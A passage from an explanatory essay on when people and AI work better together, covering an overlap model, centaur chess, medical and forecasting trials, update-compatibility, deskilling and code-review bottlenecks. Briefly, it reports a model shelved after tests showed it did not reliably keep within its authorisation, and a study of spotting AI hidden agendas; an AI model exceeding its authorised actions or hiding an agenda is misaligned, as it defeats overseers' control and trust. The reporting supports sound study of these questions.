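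- t0 is the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case, for example from past claims;
- tH is the precision of the person's own information;
- tA is the precision of the AI's information;
- L is the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

In the model, information is a large pool of small, equally useful clues. The clerk and the AI each have some of the clues, and each forms an estimate by averaging its own. If the AI uses 100 clues and the clerk also has 45 of them, L is 0.45.

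The clerk in the model is sensible in most respects. She knows how reliable she is and how reliable the AI is, and she weights each estimate by its precision. Her only mistake is to treat the two estimates as independent. Writing T for t0 + tH + tA, the expected squared errors, or losses, are:

- person alone: 1 / (t0 + tH)
- AI alone: 1 / (t0 + tA)
- the pair: 1 / T + 2·L·tA / T²

If the two estimates were independent, the pair's loss would be 1/T, lower than either of the others. The second term is the extra loss caused by the overlap. Averaging two estimates usually helps because their errors partly cancel, but errors from shared clues push both estimates in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them.

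The overlap cannot take just any value. L·tA measures how much of the clerk's own information the AI has, and the AI cannot have more of it than there is, so L can be at most tH/tA. (It also cannot exceed 1.) Within that range, the AI alone beats the pair once tA rises above

[tH − 2·L·t0 + √((tH − 2·L·t0)² + 8·L·tH·(t0 + tH))] / (4·L)

This is the automation threshold. As an example, we can set t0 and tH to 1 and L to 0.45, and compare an AI that is as good as the clerk with one that has twice her precision.

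| AI precision (tA) | Clerk alone | AI alone | Pair, counting shared evidence twice | Pair, combining perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

When tA is 1, the pair does better than either partner alone. Once tA rises above about 1.55, the pair does worse than the AI alone. When tA is 2, for example, the pair still does much better than the clerk alone, but if the unit is £1,000, the typical error is £577 when the AI works alone and £602 when the clerk adjusts its estimate. A manager who compared the clerk's errors before and after the software arrived would see them fall from £707 to £602 and would have no reason to suspect that the clerk was making the AI's estimates worse.

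With more overlap, a weak AI can make the clerk do worse. If L is 0.67 and the other values stay the same, she does best to ignore any AI with a precision below 0.68, because it mostly repeats what she knows and makes her overconfident. The pair does best between 0.68 and about 1.10, and above that the AI does best alone. If L is 0.85, the pair never does best, so the office does best to rely on the clerk until the AI's precision passes hers, and on the AI after that.

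### What could keep the person useful

The last column of the table shows the pair's loss when the clerk knows exactly how the two sets of evidence overlap and discounts the shared part. She still helps slightly when tA is 2, with a loss of 0.331 against the AI's 0.333. In this model, then, the pair does worse than the AI alone only because of how the clerk combines the estimates. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to notice shared evidence, designing screens that separate what is new from what the user already knows, and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

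The possible gain is small, though. When tA reaches 2, the AI has 90 per cent of the clerk's information, so even perfect use of the remaining tenth reduces the typical error by only about £2. She could do better if the software showed her its evidence instead of just its estimate. She could then count every clue once, and the loss would be 0.323. But an AI with all the clues could presumably count them too.

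Amin and colleagues say that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. That conclusion assumes that L stays constant while tA rises. They justify this by supposing that the AI draws more and more clues at random from a fixed pool, so it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in steady proportions. But it also acquires a growing share of what the clerk knows. In the example, the AI has 45 per cent of her information when tA is 1, about 70 per cent at the threshold and all of it when tA reaches 2.22, after which L can no longer stay at 0.45.

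The formulas give a different answer if some of the clerk's information stays out of the AI's reach. Rearranging them shows that the pair beats the AI alone whenever

2·L·tA < tH × T / (t0 + tA)

The right-hand side is always greater than tH, because T is greater than t0 + tA. So if the AI has no more than half of the clerk's information, the clerk and the AI together do better than the AI alone, however much other information the AI has and even though the clerk counts the shared evidence twice. Automation is unavoidable in this model only if the AI can access most of what the person knows.

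This makes the clerk's ability to phone the garage more important than her judgment. If somebody connects the garage's records to the software, the overlap will increase, and the pair could fall behind the AI alone even if the AI model itself doesn't change. Amin and colleagues note that the overlap can change when an AI gains new data sources or when people change how they work.

The model simplifies a great deal. Nobody can count a clerk's clues, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real jobs to later research. The clerk in the model knows exactly how precise the software is, whereas real clerks may trust it too much or too little. The thresholds show that the pair can stop doing better than the AI alone even when the AI is only moderately better than the person. Because of the simplifications, they can't be used to forecast when a particular office should stop checking.

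### Centaur chess

Chess is the best-known case of computers alone overtaking people working with computers. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could both consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers on both sides they drew 3–3. Kasparov's advantage had been partly in calculation, and the computers now helped both players with that.

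In 2005 organisers began to hold "freestyle" chess tournaments, which anyone could enter as a person, a program or a team of both (a "centaur"). Two American amateurs using three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with a machine could beat a strong program, or a strong player who used a machine with a worse method. In a 2017 book he called the combination of human strategy and a computer's tactical accuracy "overwhelming".

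*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) counts eight freestyle chess events between 2005 and 2008 and reports that centaurs, teams of humans and programs, consistently took first place. Programs were by then stronger than any human player. These wins are evidence that the best centaurs played better than a program alone, but the average centaur may have done no better than a program.

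Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, investigated what the human partners contributed. They collected the records of all official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017. A chess engine is a program that analyses positions and picks moves, and in an engine tournament the programs play alone after people have chosen and adjusted them. The researchers identified the people involved in both kinds of tournament and looked up their ordinary tournament games from 2000 onwards. With data on 112 players in 3,281 tournaments, they could compare how the same person did with and without a machine.

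In ordinary games, a player rated one standard deviation higher (about 183 points) was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. This effect almost disappeared in centaur and engine games. Engine strength made no detectable difference either, probably because good engines were cheap or free and everyone had one. Draws made up 39 per cent of ordinary games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games.

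Krakowski and colleagues found that some people were better than others at working with engines. They rated each player on earlier results in the same kind of tournament, and players rated one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This skill was unrelated to skill at ordinary chess. There was weak evidence that better chess players did worse in engine tournaments.

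Because predicting results from earlier results may seem circular, Krakowski and colleagues also checked the number of different engines a person had tried, and found that people who had tried more of them lost fewer centaur games. They could not find any published explanation of what people did to help in engine tournaments. The findings for those tournaments are also shaky because they rest on only 122 games, and one important effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used only the 74 games with full data.

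The study cannot show when people stopped helping, because its centaurs played only against other centaurs. If two people use the same engine and one does better, she has helped more than her opponent, but both might have done better still by letting the engine play unaided. In the Stockholm School of Economics' press summary, *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*, Krakowski says that business is too complex for machines to replace people completely. That may be true, but chess data cannot establish it.

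Centaur chess survives in correspondence play, where opponents have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use engines. At the highest level, almost all games now end in draws. This could mean that people no longer contribute anything, or that they still find slight improvements but both sides play too well for those improvements to decide a game. A better test would be a long series of games between centaurs and the same engines running alone on equal hardware, with starting positions chosen to produce fewer draws.

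Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated part of such a test with a chess team of two programs, one trained to imitate strong amateurs and one that had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each team faced the same opponent, and a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. When the partners were similar in strength, the better one scored 0.40 playing alone. With a strong chess engine as the manager, the team scored up to 0.50. A manager trained only to recognise which partner to trust in a given position reached 0.54, although it never saw the moves they proposed. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies, reached 0.80.

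Shoresh and Loewenstein then strengthened the self-taught partner and the opponent in steps. After the first step, both managers still did better than the stronger partner alone, but after that neither did. The oracle continued to find positions in which the weaker partner had the better move, but neither realistic manager could tell which positions those were. A person working with a strong engine has to solve the same problem, and she also has to recognise when her own preferred move is the worse one.

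All this makes it hard to say when people stopped contributing. Strong chess players seem to have lost their special advantage as early as the freestyle events, since Krakowski and colleagues found no link between ordinary chess skill and success as a centaur even in data from 2005 to 2008. People who were good at choosing and adjusting engines apparently still had an edge over other people in the years up to 2017. Nobody seems to have recorded when the best centaur stopped beating the best engine. Recent research has done little to settle this. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 onwards and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less explored subjects. They also warn against mistaking augmentation for complementarity.

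In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that software's centaur phase may be brief. Chess gives this some support, since the partnership between player and engine did not last, but it is a poor guide to how long the phase will be in software. A chess player and her engine work from the same board, so she has no information that it lacks, except perhaps about her opponent. A programmer often knows things about the customer or the company's older systems that nobody has written down. In the model above, this knowledge could keep the pair ahead for as long as the AI had no access to it. An AI that can read the company's messages and question its staff would catch up much sooner, so how long the pair stays ahead may depend as much on what the AI is allowed to access as on its ability.

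### What experiments have found in other kinds of work

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they usually did better than people alone.

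The average combines two very different results. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is roughly what one would expect if people often cannot tell when to accept the AI's answer, since someone who is better than the AI at the task is presumably also better at spotting its mistakes.

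The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so people may no longer be stronger on the same tasks. This is worrying because a checking procedure that helped when people were better at a task may make results worse once the AI is better. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks, most of them decisions with a fixed set of answers, and did not follow one task as the AI improved. They also found better results when people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, though few of the experiments tested this.

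In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, doctors using GPT-4 scored lower on a diagnosis test than GPT-4 did alone. The trial gave 50 American physicians written case descriptions to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the rest had only the reference works. Their median scores were 76 and 74 per cent respectively, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored 92 per cent.

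The doctors in the trial had received no training in using GPT-4, and the cases suited the model. Somebody had already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down, so the doctor and the model had the same facts. In a clinic, a doctor can see that a patient is limping or ask another question. The trial removed much of the doctor's work and most of the information that might have made the doctor useful, so it is weaker evidence that doctors should step aside than many people take it to be.

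A second trial by the same group, published in 2025, gave 92 physicians cases about what to do next for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. The doctors may have learned to use the model, or the new task may have made that easier. But they also took about two minutes longer per case and did no better than GPT-4 alone, so there was still no sign of complementarity. Both trials used a model that is now several generations old, so we can't tell from them how doctors would do with a current one.

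Radiology offers a more direct comparison with the model. Amin and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse, because the radiologists did not properly combine the predictions with their own observations. The model predicts this harm when overlap is high, although in practice people can also misjudge how reliable an AI is.

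### The search for complementarity in 2026

If people and AI make different mistakes, an organisation could let the AI decide most cases and pass the rest to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave 1,886 questions from nine existing tests to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions included exam problems, fact-checking, reading long documents and spotting deception.

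For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues left out one set of questions on which the AI scored 98 per cent. On the remaining questions reserved for testing, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. They then tried rules that chose between the two answers using the confidence that the AI and the people had reported. The best rule was right 69.3 per cent of the time, 0.4 points better than the AI alone. That is a difference of about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to tell whether it was real.

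The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so there was little to gain from combining them. A rule that chose the people's answers on exactly those questions could have raised the score to about 78 per cent. The actual rules achieved hardly any of that gain, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was unrelated to whether its answer was correct. Shoresh and Loewenstein's managers had the same trouble in chess.

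Xu and colleagues also tried to help people by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7. But most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People had mainly learned to accept correct answers that the AI already gave without their help.

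Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the parts on which the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but didn't improve it on questions about deception and reduced it by about 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The AI sometimes divided a question so badly that the smaller questions missed the main point. For example, when asked whether a conversation about gardening contained a deception, it might produce a series of questions about gardening.

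One of the deception tests was the exception to the general pattern. People judging whether an AI had a hidden agenda scored 83.3 per cent, against 81.7 for GPT-5-mini, but that gap is a single question out of 60. People tended to notice attempts at manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats, and a pair could benefit from that difference. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more on the science questions. A stronger model would probably have left them less to add.

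Someone who uses an AI for a new purpose does not know how accurate it will be, a difficulty that Amin and colleagues assume away. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can still be sure of gaining something by taking the AI's prediction into account. They show that she can if its predictions have at least some connection with the truth and its errors do not tend to go the same way as hers, for example if it tends to guess too low when she guesses too high. If their errors do tend to go the same way, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgment poor enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation.

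Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. When both predicted the size of each effect in 43 social science survey experiments, the human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.216, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, which tests predictions of events and on which AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters. They also corrected the human forecasts for systematic errors, then tested whether adding the AI's forecasts by their cautious rule would help. The average squared error stayed at 0.154 on ForecastBench and fell from 0.00524 to 0.00510 on the survey experiments.

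The ForecastBench figure may be unreliable because both sets of forecasts were unusually poor. Before the correction, the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 and the AI's 0.451, whereas somebody who answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Whatever made both sets so poor may also have made their errors look alike. The result for the survey experiments is more believable. In that case the AI was much less accurate than the people, which limited how much it could contribute.

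Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to argue against the obvious view. Only one of the combinations they tried, on the survey experiments, produced errors that tended to go in the opposite direction from people's. It gave the best combined forecasts there, even though it made the AI's own forecasts less accurate. A firm that buys the model that scores highest alone may therefore get one that works less well with its staff than another model would.

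None of these studies shows that a person and a current AI can't do better together than either would alone. The tasks were short, each had an answer key, and the people usually had no information that the AI lacked. Those conditions make an experiment easier to run, but they are about the least favourable for the person. An office whose clerks can phone people for information the AI lacks might get better results, though it would have to measure them to know.

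Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can tell whether a person and an AI together have done better than either alone until the right answers are known, so a clerk cannot decide from a good record whether to overrule the software on today's claim. They add that researchers know little about whether a pair's advantage lasts when a supplier updates the AI or people change how they work, so a record from last year's software may be of little use for judging this year's.

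Ferrario and colleagues also object that the usual definition ignores the resources used. A pair that is right slightly more often than the AI counts as a success even if it takes far longer. The insurance manager hired two more checkers when the software was weak. If they now improve one letter in 250, about the gain Xu and colleagues found, she would have to compare the value of that improvement with the cost of checking the other 249 letters.

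## What goes wrong in a workplace when the machine's abilities change?

The insurance manager could make that comparison for one version of the software. Suppliers replace versions every few months, while the clerks' habits, the number of checkers and the route a letter takes through the office all date from an earlier version. Some of the resulting problems come from the software's shortcomings, and others begin when it improves.

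### Trust learned from an older version

People who work with an AI learn where it makes mistakes. A clerk who has often seen the software misread handwritten repair estimates will check those carefully and pass the typed ones quickly. If an update fixes the handwriting problem but causes a few mistakes with typed estimates, she will be checking the wrong estimates, even though the software now makes fewer mistakes overall.

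*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 150 boxes, shown one at a time, was defective. An AI called Marvin suggested an answer, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

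Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. It might be wrong about every blue square, for example, and workers could discover this only from their results. Because the researchers had decided at random which boxes were defective, nobody could get better at judging boxes, and the only way to earn money reliably was to learn when to trust Marvin.

After 75 boxes, some workers received a version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time. In one group, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and these workers did better than they would have without an update. In another group, the mistakes moved to different boxes. Those workers did worse than people who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

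The payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly, so out of every 100 boxes she accepts the machine's 80 right answers and computes the other 20 herself.

| Marvin's version and the worker's habits | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, pattern known | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, mistakes a subset of the old ones, habits unchanged | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
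| New version, all mistakes in new places, habits unchanged | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| New version, worker accepts everything | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
| New version, new pattern known | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

In the worst case, the experienced worker earns less than a newcomer who accepts every answer. She loses 3 cents a box until she adjusts and gains only 0.2 cents a box afterward, so each box she handles with her old habits takes 15 later boxes to make up for.

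Ordinary training can easily shift an AI's mistakes in this way. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better overall, but it got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the first had got right. The researchers could raise this share by penalising the new model during training for mistakes on cases the old one had got right. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but a heavy one reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting updates to individual users.

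The effects may not be the same size in an office. Bansal and colleagues chose harsh penalties and trained their first models on very few examples, and the players could not judge a box for themselves, whereas a clerk can judge a claim. But the players also found out after every box whether they had been right. A clerk may hear of a bad payment only months later, so she would probably take much longer to notice that the machine was now making mistakes on different claims.

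### A boundary that people cannot see

The players had a fairly simple pattern to find. But people who use a language model face a jagged frontier, which means the AI can do some tasks and not others that look equally hard to people.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the best-known experiment on this, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after a short introduction to using it. One set of 18 tasks, about inventing and launching a new shoe, was within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of these tasks than those without it and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher.

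The researchers had designed another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a clothing company's chief executive on which brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to favour one answer, but details in the interviews supported another. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the introduction to it. The introduction may have made people more willing to rely on the tool.

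Because the researchers designed this task to make GPT-4 fail, the result doesn't measure how much of a consultant's work was beyond the model in 2023. It does show that capable professionals could not tell whether a task was within the model's abilities. GPT-4 wrote just as fluently about the brands as about the shoe. A warning written at the time that AI couldn't combine a spreadsheet with interview notes would have been useful for a year or so, but would probably be wrong about current models.

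Programming gives some idea of how the boundary has moved since. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI on their own large projects, while believing it had made them faster. They complained that the models missed things about the projects that nobody had written down. METR repeated the trial and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first one now seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. METR also found the gain hard to measure because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

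AI can also help more with some of a firm's work than with the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. When a developer started using AI, output rose by about 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not explain the difference. A manager who had tried the tools only on old code would have concluded that they were of little use.

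### The work that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't use. Taking over also tends to need more skill than the ordinary job did, because something unusual has gone wrong.

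Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. She noticed that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by hand, but their replacements would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, might need the most spending on training. The insurance office is in the same position, since its current clerks learned to judge claims by writing the letters themselves.

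People have looked for measurements to accompany the argument in her paper. The most discussed recent example is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) describes and criticises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI program that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it.

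Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations and had 28 years of experience on average, so inexperience does not explain the drop. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that overreliance on AI might be part of the reason. Another study had found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the program is running, which would be consistent with their waiting for its marks.

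The study was observational, and Zhou does not think it settles the matter. The patients examined without AI may not have been chosen at random, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. However, the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, which alone should have raised the detection rate. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 6 per 100 examinations.

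Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

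| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI program, but neither group had clearly gained or lost skill afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the thirteen doctors did worse after using the program than before, five did better and two stayed the same. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of skill.

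Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors work without the program. If so, the danger is greatest on the day the program breaks down, and much smaller a few months after a hospital stops using it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, question whether such a loss is a fault at all. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can attend to others, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the program is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two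 of his colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also raised an awkward possibility about earlier trials of the program. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the comparison groups in those trials may have done unusually badly, and the benefit of AI would look larger than it is.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such harms are. That seems right, because the best-known medical figure comes from three months at four centres. Bainbridge's argument does have good support from reasoning and from aviation.

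AI may also be changing which skills a job includes. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) compares American job requirements from 2011 to 2025 with progress in AI. Within an occupation, the abilities most exposed to AI tended to require more proficiency over time, while the most exposed occupations required a narrower range of abilities overall. The study links AI tests to job skills by the similarity of their written descriptions, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, a narrower job would give people less practice at tasks they might one day have to take over.

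### The bottleneck moves

When a machine speeds up one step of a process, work piles up at the next. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer chose to measure this by pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reads before they take effect.

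The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and developers chose when to start using AI. With stricter controls, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI use. They found little sign that people were gaming the target. The typical change got larger, and the additional changes included a higher proportion of new features and bug fixes.

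The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. This caused some delay in human review, where changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval than comparable changes by the same person. But the company mostly dealt with the extra work by having machines review changes too.

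| Share of changes | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the growth in code that no person reviewed, because the company was also making more changes. Of every 100 changes it used to make, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, it was making about 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

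It is unclear whether this did any harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the AI reviewers are good, the company may be using scarce attention sensibly. But He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The company's target counted finished changes, so it could not show that people had stopped reading a third of them.

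Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts caused most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Projects also accepted these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members.

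The same thing could easily happen at the insurance office. If the software drafts twice as many letters and the office has the same number of clerks to check them, the clerks can let letters wait, skim them, or ask another program to check them. When a clerk approves a letter without comment, the records don't show whether she read it.

### Abilities that disappear or never arrive

A firm can also lose an ability it already has. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after launching it in 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. It restored one of them, GPT-4o, to paying users within days because so many had complained. Suppliers also retire models routinely. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice, which is little time to rebuild a procedure that a firm planned to use for three years.

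Losing a tool is not always serious. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped one of its two AI coding tools in February 2026, but its developers had been using the other since July 2025, and their output kept rising.

An update can also break a procedure even when the model's name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that would run directly as code fell from 52 to 10 per cent. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code, rather than from worse programming. But if a firm fed the answers straight into another program, its system would still have broken.

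Other firms plan on an ability before they have it. OpenAI had intended to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. A customer who had timed a product or a round of redundancies for October would have been left without the model, even though it may well have been able to do the work.

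More often, firms misjudge what a system can already do. In Rohde's account of how this can happen, an AI produces plausible work, managers infer that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and they stop hiring. The problems appear later, as the work needs more checking and fewer juniors learn the trade. His paper is a theoretical synthesis with no new data, but two well-documented cases fit the first steps he describes.

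Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which it said later in 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents. The assistant could evidently handle most of the chats, but Klarna had overestimated how much of its customer service consisted of chats like those.

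In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and offered the staff the chance to stay.

### Improvement, loss of access and overestimation

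In Bansal and colleagues' game and at the software company, trouble came when the machine improved but people kept habits or staffing that had suited a weaker one. The same happens when an AI passes the automation threshold and its checkers keep correcting it. Firms also suffer when they lose access to a model because its supplier suspends, retires or alters it. Overestimating AI led the consultants to give wrong advice about the clothing brands, and led Klarna and Commonwealth Bank to cut staff. The customer waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been too optimistic, but about the release date rather than the model's ability.

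If the loss of skill is real, the colonoscopy findings fit two of these causes. A useful program gave doctors less reason to search for themselves, and patients were worse off only when doctors worked without it. A workplace can go for years without noticing this kind of damage, because it doesn't show while the software is running.

A precaution against one cause of trouble may not help with another, or may make it worse. The insurance manager's extra checkers protect her if the software is weaker than it looks. If they also keep in practice by writing some letters themselves, they protect her if the supplier withdraws it. But after a large improvement in the software, she may be paying them to make good letters worse, and she could not remove them if a rule required a human check. Regular retesting would show her when the software had become better than the clerks, or that it had never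 been as good as she thought, but it would not help if the supplier switched the software off.

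## What happens to tests and safety arguments that depend on a machine being unable to do something?

The insurance manager would be glad to see her software improve, even if it left her with too many checkers, but other people rely on machines being unable to do something. A website may admit anyone who can read a distorted word, on the assumption that programs cannot. An AI company may release a model because testers found that it could not help with a serious attack. Each loses its safeguard if machines become able to do these things.

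### CAPTCHAs

In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, used this story to explain why websites need to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can create and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Yahoo! was already using one, in which users had to read a distorted word, to stop programs from opening email accounts in bulk.

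The reasoning came from cryptography, where engineers rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed relying on unsolved problems in AI:

- Most people pass the test with a success rate above some level β.
- Anyone with a program that passes more often than a lower level η could use it to solve a particular AI problem.
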